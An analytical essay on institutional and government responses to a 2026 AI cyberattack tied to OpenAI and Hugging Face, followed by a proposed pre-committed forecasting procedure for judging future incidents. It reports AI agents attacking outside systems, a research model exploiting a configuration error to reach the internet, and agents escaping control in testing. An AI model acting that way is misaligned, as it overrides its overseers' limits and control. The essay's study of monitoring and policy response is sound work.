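OpenAI describes its response to the attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters on any task that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

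OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, already required safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Platformer quoted OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards. Safety experts thought the July attack showed hacking ability at the "Critical" level, but OpenAI didn't reply when Platformer asked whether the promise applied.

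On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in a different model, Astra, and would slow its development under the framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The promise apparently had some effect, but OpenAI decided when it applied and spoke of slowing down where the framework had said "halt".

Training stopped again from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it was again training its most advanced models, now without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

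### What governments did

Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August. Their leader on the issue, Greg Casar, called the company's reply "insufficient" and set a new deadline of 15 September. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to 80,000 Hours. On 10 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour.

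The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

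The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This count matters more for estimating risk than the lawsuit itself, but it would be much more useful with the number of tests and the severity of each case.

| Response | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Over |
| No live internet access in training; wider monitoring | In force when OpenAI described them in November |
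| Letter on pacing AI development | Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed slower development in September; no international agreement |
| House and Senate inquiries | Deadlines passed; apparently no published findings |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | Not law |
| Pledge by over 100 companies to cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks | Never binding |
| California's lawsuit | Pending |
| Outside assessors inside OpenAI | Started in November |

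OpenAI had always meant the pauses to be temporary, so their end doesn't show that it lost interest. The lasting measures are a better test. OpenAI estimates that monitoring continues to add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The September episode is modest evidence that monitoring is worth the extra computing. In July the company's alarms went off only after the attack, while in September its monitors caught the model and the company stopped training.

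OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessors from METR and three other organisations. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### The case against acting on alarm

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how public concern about a risk can reinforce itself. People who know little about a danger treat other people's alarm as evidence. Others express alarm, or keep their doubts to themselves, to protect their reputations. This talk makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely, and people talk about it more. Campaigners can start the process deliberately.

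Governments may then adopt expensive rules against whatever people think just happened. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996. Many people suspected a bomb, and the government ordered new airport security measures. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded.

Some of what followed the July attack fits this account. Hugging Face's chief executive presented the attack as an argument for open models, which anyone can download, and asked for $100 million. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations with a similar message. Platformer considered the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. Institutions also risk preparing only for a repeat of the last incident. OpenAI's ban on internet access covers training, but employees later use the same models with access to the internet and company systems, and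 the next incident could begin during that use.

There is little sign of a cascade among the public, though. 80,000 Hours reports that half of Americans told YouGov in September that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, up from 45% in April. Social pressure also discouraged alarm. When Platformer's author posted on Bluesky about the agents' behaviour, many of the replies were hostile, and some dismissed the attack as marketing.

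Kuran and Sunstein wanted experts less exposed to public moods to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. But concern tends to fade after a disaster, so people who wait for calm may never act. Kahn and Forlini report that years of warnings about AI systems escaping control had not led to action, and that some security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI". President Trump's June 2026 executive order invited companies to let the government test their models before release, but ruled out using the order to create compulsory licensing.

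The reply gives a convincing reason to act while people are paying attention, but a rule written in the same week may still be a bad one. Lawmakers sometimes compromise by giving emergency rules an expiry date. Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A better compromise is to write the plan during a calm period and use the incident only to determine when it takes effect.

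### A procedure for the next incident

A person or an institution could do this in five steps:

1. Write down which incidents to expect over the next year, how likely each is if the danger is serious and if it isn't, and what the estimate should be afterwards.
2. Decide in advance what to do if the estimate crosses a threshold, and what would reverse that decision.
3. When an incident happens, record a fresh estimate at once, then again after three months and after twelve, without looking at the earlier answers.
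4. Record quiet evidence on fixed dates, including audits, technical reports and months in which nothing happened.
5. Score the forecasts at the end of the year.

Suppose an official must decide whether to make AI companies admit outside auditors. At the start of 2027 the official thinks there is a 40% chance that containment often fails, and commits to requiring audits if this passes 60%. The official lists three possible events:

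| Event in 2027 | Chance if containment often fails | Chance if it doesn't | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company finds an old escape in its records | 90% | 75% | 44% | 21% |
| A random check finds escapes in more than one test run in 10,000 | 60% | 20% | 67% | 25% |
| Agents attack an outside organisation without orders | 50% | 10% | 77% | 27% |

In March a company discovers that an AI system escaped some time ago, and the lurid details lead the news for a week. The official immediately estimates the risk at 65%, which is high enough to require audits, but following the written plan produces an estimate of 44%. By June the official's estimate has fallen to 48% although nothing reassuring has happened, which suggests that the first reaction was too strong.

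In July a random check finds escapes in more than one run in 10,000. Few newspapers mention it, and the official's own estimate rises only to 52%. But applying the written figures to both events gives an estimate of 71%, so the official requires audits. Without the plan, the official would have acted on the weak evidence in March and ignored the strong evidence in July.

No attack happens by the end of the year, so the written estimate falls to 57%. If 60% were also the threshold for ending the audits, the official would cancel them after a few months and might soon have to restart them. A lower threshold for ending them, perhaps 40%, avoids this.

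The official's figures also imply forecasts of 81%, 36% and 26% for the three events. The first two happened and the third didn't, so the average squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by, but several years of scores would show whether the official's expectations deserve trust.

All the numbers in such a plan are guesses. Their main advantage is that the official made them before knowing which answer would be convenient. If an incident isn't on the list, the official can still write down the two chances before reading the commentary. Some incidents will show that the original question was badly framed, and the official should then abandon the plan and record why.

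### Evidence that these steps help

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts comes from research on other topics. For instance, Fischhoff's work on hindsight is a good reason to write expectations down beforehand.

Good experimental evidence supports scored forecasting. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave randomly chosen participants in a forecasting tournament less than an hour of training in probability. The trained group's errors were 6 to 11% smaller than the untrained group's in each of four years. Practice also helped. Because the questions resolved soon, the result supports scoring forecasts of incidents more than it supports anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

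Waiting before giving a second estimate may also help. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people factual questions twice and averaged each person's two answers. Including an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as including another person's guess, but a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much. The delay probably lets people think of different considerations. Over three or twelve months, new evidence will also arrive, so comparing the estimates with the written record would be more useful than averaging them.

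*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that" and found that they had a medium to large effect on whether people achieved their goals. But these were mostly personal goals, and someone who follows a plan to exercise more doesn't lose ground to competitors by doing so. OpenAI's experience with its framework suggests that an institution's commitment needs a trigger that outsiders can check.

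### A better record of how people react

Applying the same procedure to a large group would produce the data that researchers lack. The group should be a fixed panel, as in LEAP, but should answer identically worded questions every month on dates set in advance. Panelists should also say which incidents they have heard of, and specialists who don't see the panel's answers should rate each incident's severity.

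Such a panel would be much more useful if researchers also described several possible incidents in advance and asked panelists what their estimate would be after each one. Suppose panelists whose estimate is 5% say that an attack like July's would raise it to 6%, but after a similar attack they raise it to 9%. Either the attack provided evidence that the description had left out, or they overreacted by their own standard. Researchers could make this comparison without knowing the true risk, but they would need several years of data because major incidents are rare.
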